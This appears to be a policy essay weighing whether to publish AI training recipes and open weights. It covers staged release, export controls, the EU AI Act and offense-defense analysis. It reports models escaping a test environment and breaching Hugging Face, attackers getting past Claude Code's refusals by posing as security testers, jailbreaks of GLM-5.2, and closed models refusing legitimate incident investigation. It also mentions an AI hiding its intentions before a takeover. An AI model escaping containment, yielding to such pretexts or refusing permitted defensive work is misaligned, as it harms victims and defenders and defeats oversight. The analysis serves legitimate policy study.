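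Security specialists don't usually publish everything at once. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the owner privately and publishes after a delay, giving the owner time to fix it. Someone who develops an attack recipe against a particular company's model can do the same, but this doesn't work for a general method such as DAPO, because no single company could fix the problem.

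### Options between secrecy and full publication

Partnership on AI lists several ways to publish AI research gradually. Researchers can delay publication until protective measures are ready, until a date announced in advance, or until a particular event, such as a competitor coming close to the same result. They can also share the work with trusted groups first, or publish some parts and withhold others. These methods reduce the number of people who can misuse the work and give others time to prepare, but the organisation doesn't expect any of them to prevent misuse permanently.

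Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights until 28 August. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards first, the German site KIberblick reported in *GLM-5.3*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, called it the first time a Chinese laboratory had delayed a release for safety reasons, according to eWeek. Z.ai also started a programme on 14 August that let maintainers of open-source software have a GLM model scan their code for bugs, Axios reported.

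The delay gave those maintainers two weeks to find and fix some flaws before anyone could download the new model. It did little for the model's safeguards, which simple techniques still bypassed most of the time when Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 after its release. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. It released them under its own licence, listed as "glm-5.3" on the model page, *GLM-5.3*, but a licence is weak protection against people who intend to break the law. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

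A delay is more useful when defenders have the model in the meantime. In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before criminals had a comparable model. GLM-5.3's weights came out almost five months later. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a fix and users have to install it, so even five months may be too short for some systems.

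A delay in publishing a recipe has to be long enough for defenders to run the training themselves. If a new method produced much better attacking models, large developers could use a few months to train against them. Other groups might rediscover the method in that time, which would make the delay less useful.

**Vetted access.** A developer can limit access to a model or recipe to people it has checked. This keeps out casual wrongdoers and still allows some independent research. But anyone can claim to be a researcher, and Partnership on AI warns that checking such claims takes resources and leads to accusations of gatekeeping. Checks can also exclude defenders who need help quickly. According to Axios, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models because safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests.

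Vetting protects a recipe less well than it protects a hosted model. A company can close the account of a customer who misuses a hosted model, but it can't take back a training method after sharing it, and every additional recipient could leak it.

**Hosted training with monitoring.** A company can run the training on its own machines and let customers supply the tasks. Customers benefit from the company's method without seeing its code, and the company can watch for misuse and stop a run. Thinking Machines Lab's policy for staged releases includes hosted fine-tuning, monitored API access and vetting of defenders. The company says it will choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, and may later open a model it first held back if defences have improved.

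The company acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare for them, but that wider access also lets in more people who could misuse them. The stages therefore have to follow one another quickly enough for the defenders' work to stay relevant. The company also loses control of a model once customers can download the trained weights, as they can with its own service, Tinker. A stricter host would keep the weights, but customers with confidential data or unreliable internet connections might then be unable to use the model. The policy sets stages for releasing models but not for publishing training methods.

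One option is to publish a method without its data or environments, as DeepSeek did for R1. This slowed exact reproductions. Hugging Face expected to need large new datasets for the RL stage of Open-R1, and the group that tried to rerun Echo lacked most of its tasks. But an attacker seldom needs an exact copy. Someone training a model for fraud has to write new tasks anyway, and a language model can help write them. Withholding the data and environments often hurts scientists more, because many of their experiments require changing one thing and keeping the rest the same.

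Withholding environments makes the most sense when those environments teach the dangerous skill directly, as a large collection of exploitation tasks might. The developer could still publish the algorithm, the ordinary coding tasks and the settings. This works only if the developer correctly identifies the dangerous part. Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical case in which an organisation gets this wrong and a student reconstructs the system from the published parts.

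The same organisation suggests releasing code that runs on one chip and withholding code that scales to hundreds. Withholding scaling code offers little protection for RL today, because frameworks such as verl and slime already include it and are free to download.

The effect of one developer's restraint also depends on what others do. Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that no common standard existed for deciding when to release weights, so one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A company can also cite safety when it mainly wants to protect its trade secrets. Outsiders can partly check the motive by asking whether the company has given a date or condition for release, and whether defenders have access in the meantime.

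### What current rules cover

Most rules on open AI apply to models. A recipe that a developer publishes without a model falls largely outside them:

| Rules | Published weights | Published recipe |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Generally exempt | Generally exempt |
| EU AI Act | Covered, with fewer duties for many open models | Not covered on its own |
| Framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai (voluntary) | Covered for frontier models | Not covered on its own |

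US export controls can require a licence to send sensitive technology abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the country. But the Export Administration Regulations generally don't apply to technology and software that someone has published without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website counts as publishing it. Ai2's training code for Olmo 3 is therefore exempt, although the government could in principle control similar code that a company kept secret.

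In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have been the first to control the weights of the most powerful closed models. It exempted published weights. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule.

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a government export-control directive of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, even inside the United States, access to its closed models Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Export controls can therefore lead a company to take a hosted model offline, but the government has no comparable way to disable a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

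Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right points. For a recipe, one such point is the supply of chips. Controlling chips can limit large-scale training, but it does little about a run that needs four chips for a day.

Congress could try to restrict publication directly, but the First Amendment would be an obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code. It is less clear whether courts would treat weights the same way. A US law would also have limited effect on recipes from China, where DAPO and slime originated. Axios reported in August 2026 that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

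The EU AI Act normally requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to prepare technical documentation for regulators and give information to businesses that build on the model. An open-source exemption removes both duties. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Exempt developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content.

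The exemption doesn't require the developer to publish training code, settings, RL environments or the data itself, so a company can qualify even if nobody could rebuild its model. Unlike a closed developer, an open one doesn't have to prepare technical documentation that includes a description of the training methods and main design choices. Regulators would have received that description in confidence, so it wouldn't have helped outsiders repeat the training.

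The exemption from those duties doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100s. At 400 trillion operations a second per chip, that is roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Ai2 publishes far more about such models than the exemption requires.

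People who use a recipe to retrain somebody else's model will rarely have duties under the Act. The European Commission's guidelines treat them as the provider of a new model if they use more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Even Olmo 3's full post-training took only about a fifth as long as its pretraining. The Commission's voluntary code of practice is also addressed to companies that provide models. According to Özcan and colleagues, it encourages safeguards before release because developers can't easily monitor open-weight models afterwards.

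Concordia AI and Z.ai have published more specific guidelines, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which adapt an existing framework for frontier AI to models that anyone can download. The guidelines recommend that developers consider where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Because developers can't restrict or withdraw weights after release, the guidelines call for extra precautions at a lower level of dangerous capability than for a closed model.

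The framework covers only open-weight models with near-frontier capabilities in risky areas. Tse and colleagues note that most of these releases leave out the training pipeline and datasets. They say the benefits of openness depend on whether developers share these as well, but the misuse risks they list all come from access to weights. The framework would not cover a laboratory that published a powerful new RL method but kept its weights private, even if other developers could apply the method to GLM-5.3 the next day.

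## Whether open release raises or lowers overall risk

Withholding a training recipe reduces misuse only if publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes the factors that determine which side benefits more from AI research in general.

Publishing a method doesn't help attackers who would have learned it anyway, from their own experiments or from somebody else, or those who can't apply it. The attackers who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to use a method but not to discover it. Suppose 100 criminal groups want to use a new training method. If 15 would have worked it out themselves and 60 couldn't get it to run even with the code, publication helps the remaining 25.

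Defenders also gain only if the knowledge is new to them and they can apply it. For that to protect anyone, somebody has to look for a fix, an effective fix has to exist, and it has to reach the people at risk. Flaws in ordinary software often meet these conditions. A company that learns of a flaw in its browser can usually correct it and send the new version to most users within days. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, people discussing AI had borrowed the idea that disclosure favours defence from software security. They argue that it often holds for software flaws but that people can't assume it holds for AI research.

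The framework doesn't include weights for its factors, so two people can agree about every factor and still disagree about whether to publish. It is also limited to comparing misuse with protection against misuse. Open recipes have helped researchers study why models learn to cheat during training. That research could prevent accidents, so an estimate of overall risk has to include this benefit.

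### Two recipes with different answers

The factors give different results for a recipe that trains attackers of closed services and for a general RL recipe that somebody applies to open weights:

| Factor | Recipe for attacking closed services | General RL recipe applied to open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have had it anyway? | Partly, since older attack recipes are public but fail against some newer models | Mostly, since several good recipes are public |
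| Can attackers apply it? | Yes, with a small model, if they can keep querying the service | Yes for small models, but the strongest ones need a large cluster |
| Would defenders have had it anyway? | The largest developers have private versions | Large developers would, and most potential victims have no use for it |
| Does a fix exist? | A partial one, which is to train the service against the attacks | It depends on the harm |
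| Does the fix reach people? | Yes, when the owner updates the service | Often slowly, one victim at a time |

The attack recipe that Yin and colleagues published in September 2026 belongs in the middle column. Two earlier public recipes had never succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna, so the new one gave attackers a working recipe they had lacked. It also gave OpenAI new information, because Luna was still vulnerable after OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red.

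Once OpenAI and attackers both have the recipe, OpenAI has the easier task. It can run the attack on its own model without risking a ban, add the successful texts to its next round of training, and replace the model for every customer at once. An attacker may then have to pay for more training. The fix may be only partial, though, as it was when Meta updated Muse Spark. Publishing a recipe like this most clearly helps defenders if the company under attack gets it some weeks before everyone else.

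A firm that has built its agent on a downloaded model is in a worse position against the same recipe, because fixes don't reach it automatically. Yin and colleagues' attacking model also broke DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model it had never been trained against. DeepSeek could train a more resistant version, but each firm would have to hear about it, test it and install it.

Suppose a group uses DAPO, a general recipe with no particular target, to make a downloaded model better at writing fraudulent emails. The recipe is nearly useless to defenders against this harm. The emails work because people believe them, and no company can repair that weakness. A bank can delay suspicious payments and warn its customers, but knowing DAPO's clipping limits doesn't help it do either.

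Attackers may gain little from another release too. By late 2026 a fraudster could choose between DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, TMAX and others, so one more recipe of the same quality would add little compared with the first. A new recipe would help attackers more if it did something the existing ones can't, such as produce the jump in hacking ability between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Part of that recipe is already known. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had agents build the training environments and, for some tasks, the reward signals. A separate grader agent first checked that each task was solvable. Z.ai built each grader without showing it the reference solution, and used its verdicts only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an untouched or unfinished one. Another developer could copy this procedure from the description alone. It addresses weak tests, which Ivison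 and colleagues found in most of their own tasks.

Unlike the skills used for fraud, the skills used for hacking are also useful for defense. A model that finds a flaw can help the software's maintainers fix it. According to Axios, Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai has a reason to present its models as useful for defense, and finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. A better training recipe for hacking agents could plausibly help either attackers or defenders more, depending on how fast fixes spread.

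### Release that nobody can reverse

In late July 2026, officials in Washington were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He objected to releasing dangerous ones, because developers can hardly monitor their use or apply guardrails to them and can't withdraw them.

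The argument is strongest for biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with the Covid vaccine programme. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, a fix might exist but would reach people far too late. The scale of the harm also matters. If a release helped 1,000 laboratories and one terrorist group, counting the beneficiaries would not show whether it was safe.

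Amodei proposes mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. The tests should then show whether open models pose a greater risk and whether developers can reduce it.

The statement is about weights, but its point about irreversibility also applies to recipes, since nobody can recall a published training method. Its remedy, testing, is harder to apply because a recipe has no abilities to measure. A tester would have to use the recipe to train the strongest model that anyone can download, measure the result, and repeat this whenever a stronger model came out. For a small recipe, this would cost far more than developing it did.

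Amodei ranks misuse as the second danger and is more concerned that authoritarian governments will build the most powerful models. Amodei says in the statement that this danger is the same whether or not a government's models have open weights. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would ordinarily allow. A published recipe that saves computing would weaken chip controls in much the same way, although Amodei doesn't discuss recipes in the statement. American developers also benefit from Chinese recipes, including DAPO.

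Critics point to Anthropic's commercial interest in closed models. Fortune reported in August 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's strategy "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only it can easily meet. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, repeats a claim by an unnamed source close to the administration that leading AI laboratories or their allies lobby for a ban on open weights every three to five months. The source didn't say which laboratories, so the claim doesn't contradict Amodei. Amodei also points out that banning American businesses from using these models would protect US AI companies from competition without stopping criminals.

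The interest is a reason to look for independent evidence. Two government institutes have independently measured GLM-5.3's hacking ability, but the claim about biology is harder to check because it concerns future models.

### Models that defenders can run themselves

In an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), 25 companies accepted that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that a prohibition would still be the wrong response, because attackers will use advanced AI anyway and defenders need comparably capable models to detect and respond to them. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, shared the letter on X and wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Fortune.

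Nvidia said in a blog post that defenders who can't run and adapt advanced AI on their own machines are constrained "at exactly the moment speed matters most". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes the post alongside a case from the same month that seemed to confirm this.

In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face. It uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's software run hostile code. It then collected passwords and access keys and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and no sign of tampering with public models.

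To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first sent the material to leading closed models through their commercial services. The models' safeguards blocked it because it contained real attack commands and they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune later identified the models that refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, where it finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and no stolen passwords left the company in the process.

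The intruder was a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. They had escaped from a closed test environment while working on a benchmark. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, so this was an accident rather than misuse. Keeping the models' weights and recipes secret did not prevent it.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, discussed the case in a letter to readers, *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). Ng wrote that frontier laboratories had described open models as dangerous and their own guarded models as the defence, and that the opposite had just happened. Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for help with clearly criminal acts. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a similar experience that Ng's own team had soon afterwards, when Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused the team's request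 for a security check of a program called OpenWorker.

These cases are good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate defenders, but weaker evidence that defenders need open weights. Anthropic could have offered vetted investigators a version of its model that accepts attack logs, and Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. But vetting takes time, and a company attacked at the weekend may not be able to wait. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. It also has an interest in the matter, since its business is hosting open models and it signed the industry letter.

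The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) emphasises that the model that helped Hugging Face was Chinese, and that the company had tried American models first. Officials were reportedly considering a ban that would have prevented Hugging Face from using the Chinese model.

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe accepts arguments from both sides of the dispute. Saxe expects criminals to sell access to near-frontier open-weight models through an underground market, as they already do with malware and stolen passwords. Buyers would then need neither chips nor engineering skill. Meanwhile, Saxe complains, most defenders couldn't use Claude Mythos, which runs on servers where Anthropic's staff watch for misuse. By this account, the worst arrangement is for attackers to have a strong open model while defenders wait for permission to use a slightly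 stronger closed one.

This dispute is entirely about weights. Z.ai had not published GLM-5.2's full recipe, and Hugging Face didn't need it to read a log. A recipe would help with slower work, such as a security company training its own model to recognise attacks. The industry letter says that open weights let outsiders examine a model's behaviour, find weaknesses and develop safeguards. Outsiders can find many weaknesses with the weights alone, but they usually need the recipe to trace the causes.

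Amodei disputes the letter's general claim, writing that wide access is at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. Neither side has measured which group benefits more.

### Competition and concentrated power

More of the industry letter is about economics than about security. According to the letter, companies that build on open weights can choose a cheap model for simple work, keep control of their data, and avoid dependence on one supplier. Its argument linking this to safety is that a few closed models would be single points of failure, because a breach or hidden defect in one could affect thousands of businesses.

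A popular open-weight model can be a single point of failure too. An attack text that works against one copy will probably work against the others, and no owner can update them all. Openness reduces this danger only if businesses are spread across several models.

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, considers preventing mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models and would treat the technology as a public good, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If AI comes to do much of the work in an economy, a company that can cut off access has power over everyone who relies on it. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework doesn't cover this danger, because the company wouldn't need to misuse any published knowledge.

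Seger's point, as reported, is about models that people can download, but it applies differently to recipes. People who have a model's weights can use it without its developer's approval, but the weights alone don't enable them to make the next model. If Z.ai or Meta stopped publishing weights, users would keep the last version and slowly fall behind, whereas a public recipe would let other developers continue. Only organisations with a great deal of computing could continue at the frontier, so recipes there mostly spread power from a handful of companies to a somewhat larger group of companies, universities and governments, though recipes for small models spread it much further.

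The industry letter comes closest to discussing training recipes in its call for government investment in "shared training assets", which it lists as datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. It also calls for cheaper computing for startups and researchers, many of whom couldn't otherwise use those assets.

The signatories also have business interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model, so it gains when thousands of companies do so. Cloud companies gain too, because they rent out the machines. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Within weeks, OpenAI, Google and Amazon had joined a much longer list. OpenAI and Google both sell closed models that compete with open ones, so the signatories' business interests no longer explain the letter as well.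 Anthropic is not on the list. The companies that signed gave up little, since the letter doesn't commit them to publishing weights, let alone recipes.

### What attackers have done so far

The best-documented cases of criminals using AI involve existing models. If published recipes had greatly helped attackers, investigators might by now have found criminals using models they had trained themselves.

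In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, a coding agent that runs on a closed model, to try to break into about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few. The group got past the model's refusals by presenting the work as legitimate security testing. In the same month Google's threat intelligence team described malware that a Russian military hacking group had used in Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, through Hugging Face's public service, and ran the commands that came back. Both groups relied on prompts and did not have to train anything.

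The evidence from 2026 is thinner but supports the same conclusion. In June a consultant at the security company GuidePoint told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that some had got the model to explain how users could bypass its limits. The hackers could have retrained the model to stop refusing, but apparently had no need to, because a jailbreak takes only a prompt.

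Legitimate researchers show how much people can get out of a model without training it. Lawfare notes that specialists who look for software flaws are getting better at using open-weight models to find them. Criminals can learn the same techniques and use them with every later model.

In August 2026 the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios. An agent consists of a model and the software that lets the model act, and "open-source" could describe either one. Attackers can connect open-source agent software to a closed model, or to an open-weight model that they have downloaded and left unchanged. The description therefore doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights, and it gives even less reason to think they used a training recipe.

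Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of the same month. Nathan Lambert, who co-developed TMAX and writes the newsletter Interconnects, had been arguing against alarm about open weights since April. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that an open model as capable as Mythos would be more serious than earlier scares, because computer systems are clearly vulnerable. But the risk would depend partly on what it takes to build and run a model of that size.

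By early October, Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that Mythos set, but saw "little public evidence that much has changed". Donweb's *GLM-5.3*, a Spanish-language article, made the stronger claim that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model by 6 October, 39 days after the release of its weights. Lambert also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April. He thought security incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of an existing trend.

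Later that month, companies disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began calling it "Black October". The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, dated 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert wrote that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains software, and that some safety researchers deserved more credit for predicting a period of instability.

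A wave of disclosures is hard to interpret because some of them may come from defenders. Each one means that somebody found a flaw, and often that a fix is on its way. Lambert describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to bring victims to the site. The experiment shows that a small group can now produce a serious attack with a free model, but the group could also report what it found to Firefox's developers.

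Lambert also has a stake in the outcome, since Lambert develops open recipes and runs a company, Interconnects AI, that signed the industry letter. The October posts are mostly about weights, but they offer some indirect reassurance about recipes, because if an openly available model of this strength hasn't caused a disaster, a recipe that makes much weaker models is unlikely to.

### How much the lack of reports can tell

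Most public knowledge of misuse comes from companies that can see how their models are used. Anthropic noticed the Chinese group because it was using Anthropic's servers. When criminals download a model and run it themselves, no provider can see their requests or ban them. A count of published cases would therefore make closed models look more popular with criminals than they are. It would also leave out any training that criminals do on rented or stolen chips.

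Victims can see what an attacker did, but seldom which model was involved. When Hugging Face first disclosed its intrusion, it had a log of every recorded action but still couldn't tell whether the intruder was a jailbroken closed model or an open-weight one without restrictions. The public learned the answer because OpenAI knew what its own models had been doing. Had it been a downloaded model, there might have been nobody who could identify it. It would be even harder to tell that a criminal had also retrained the model, since a fraudulent email looks the same whether its author used RL or a good prompt.

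A simple calculation shows how little 39 quiet days can rule out. Assume that investigators would have publicly linked any one serious attack to GLM-5.3 in that time with a probability of 10%, independently of the others. If n attacks took place, the chance of no public link is

$$P(\text{no public link}) = 0.9^{\,n}$$

If each serious attack has a 10% chance of being reported, the chance of seeing no reports is 59% with five attacks and 12% with 20. A lack of reports is therefore evidence against dozens of serious attacks but is quite compatible with a handful. The 10% is a guess, and a higher figure would make the lack of reports more informative. Attackers also need time to adopt a new model, and investigations often take months, so a lack of reports is least informative in the first weeks after a release.

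The same lack of reports is better evidence against a catastrophe. If attackers had shut down hospitals or power grids across a country, everyone would have noticed, whichever model was responsible. Lambert was arguing against predictions of such attacks, and the argument holds up well for the weeks it covered. It is much weaker on ordinary theft and espionage, and it doesn't apply to models that don't exist yet.

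How much this uncertainty should worry a developer depends on whether the harm would come with warning. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society has to prepare for a takeover by a superintelligent AI before seeing one, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. Criminal hacking, by contrast, might cause billions of dollars in damage, but the damage would be visible, and governments and companies could respond as it grew. On this view, there is no need to restrict open weights in advance because of hackers.

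That reasoning applies to harms that occur as many small incidents, but not to Amodei's example of an engineered virus, where the first unmistakable evidence might be a pandemic. Retraining with a general RL recipe seems closer to hacking than to biology in this respect, because such recipes have so far improved models' performance in mathematics, programming and terminal work, and contain little of the specialised knowledge that a biological attack requires.

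Waiting for evidence is also less useful for a published recipe than for a service, because a service's owner can change it when misuse appears, but a developer can't take back a recipe. The developer can instead hold the recipe back and publish it a year later. Researchers would lose a year of work with it, however, and the delay would protect nobody if another group published an equivalent in the meantime. DAPO provided one two months after DeepSeek released R1 without its code.
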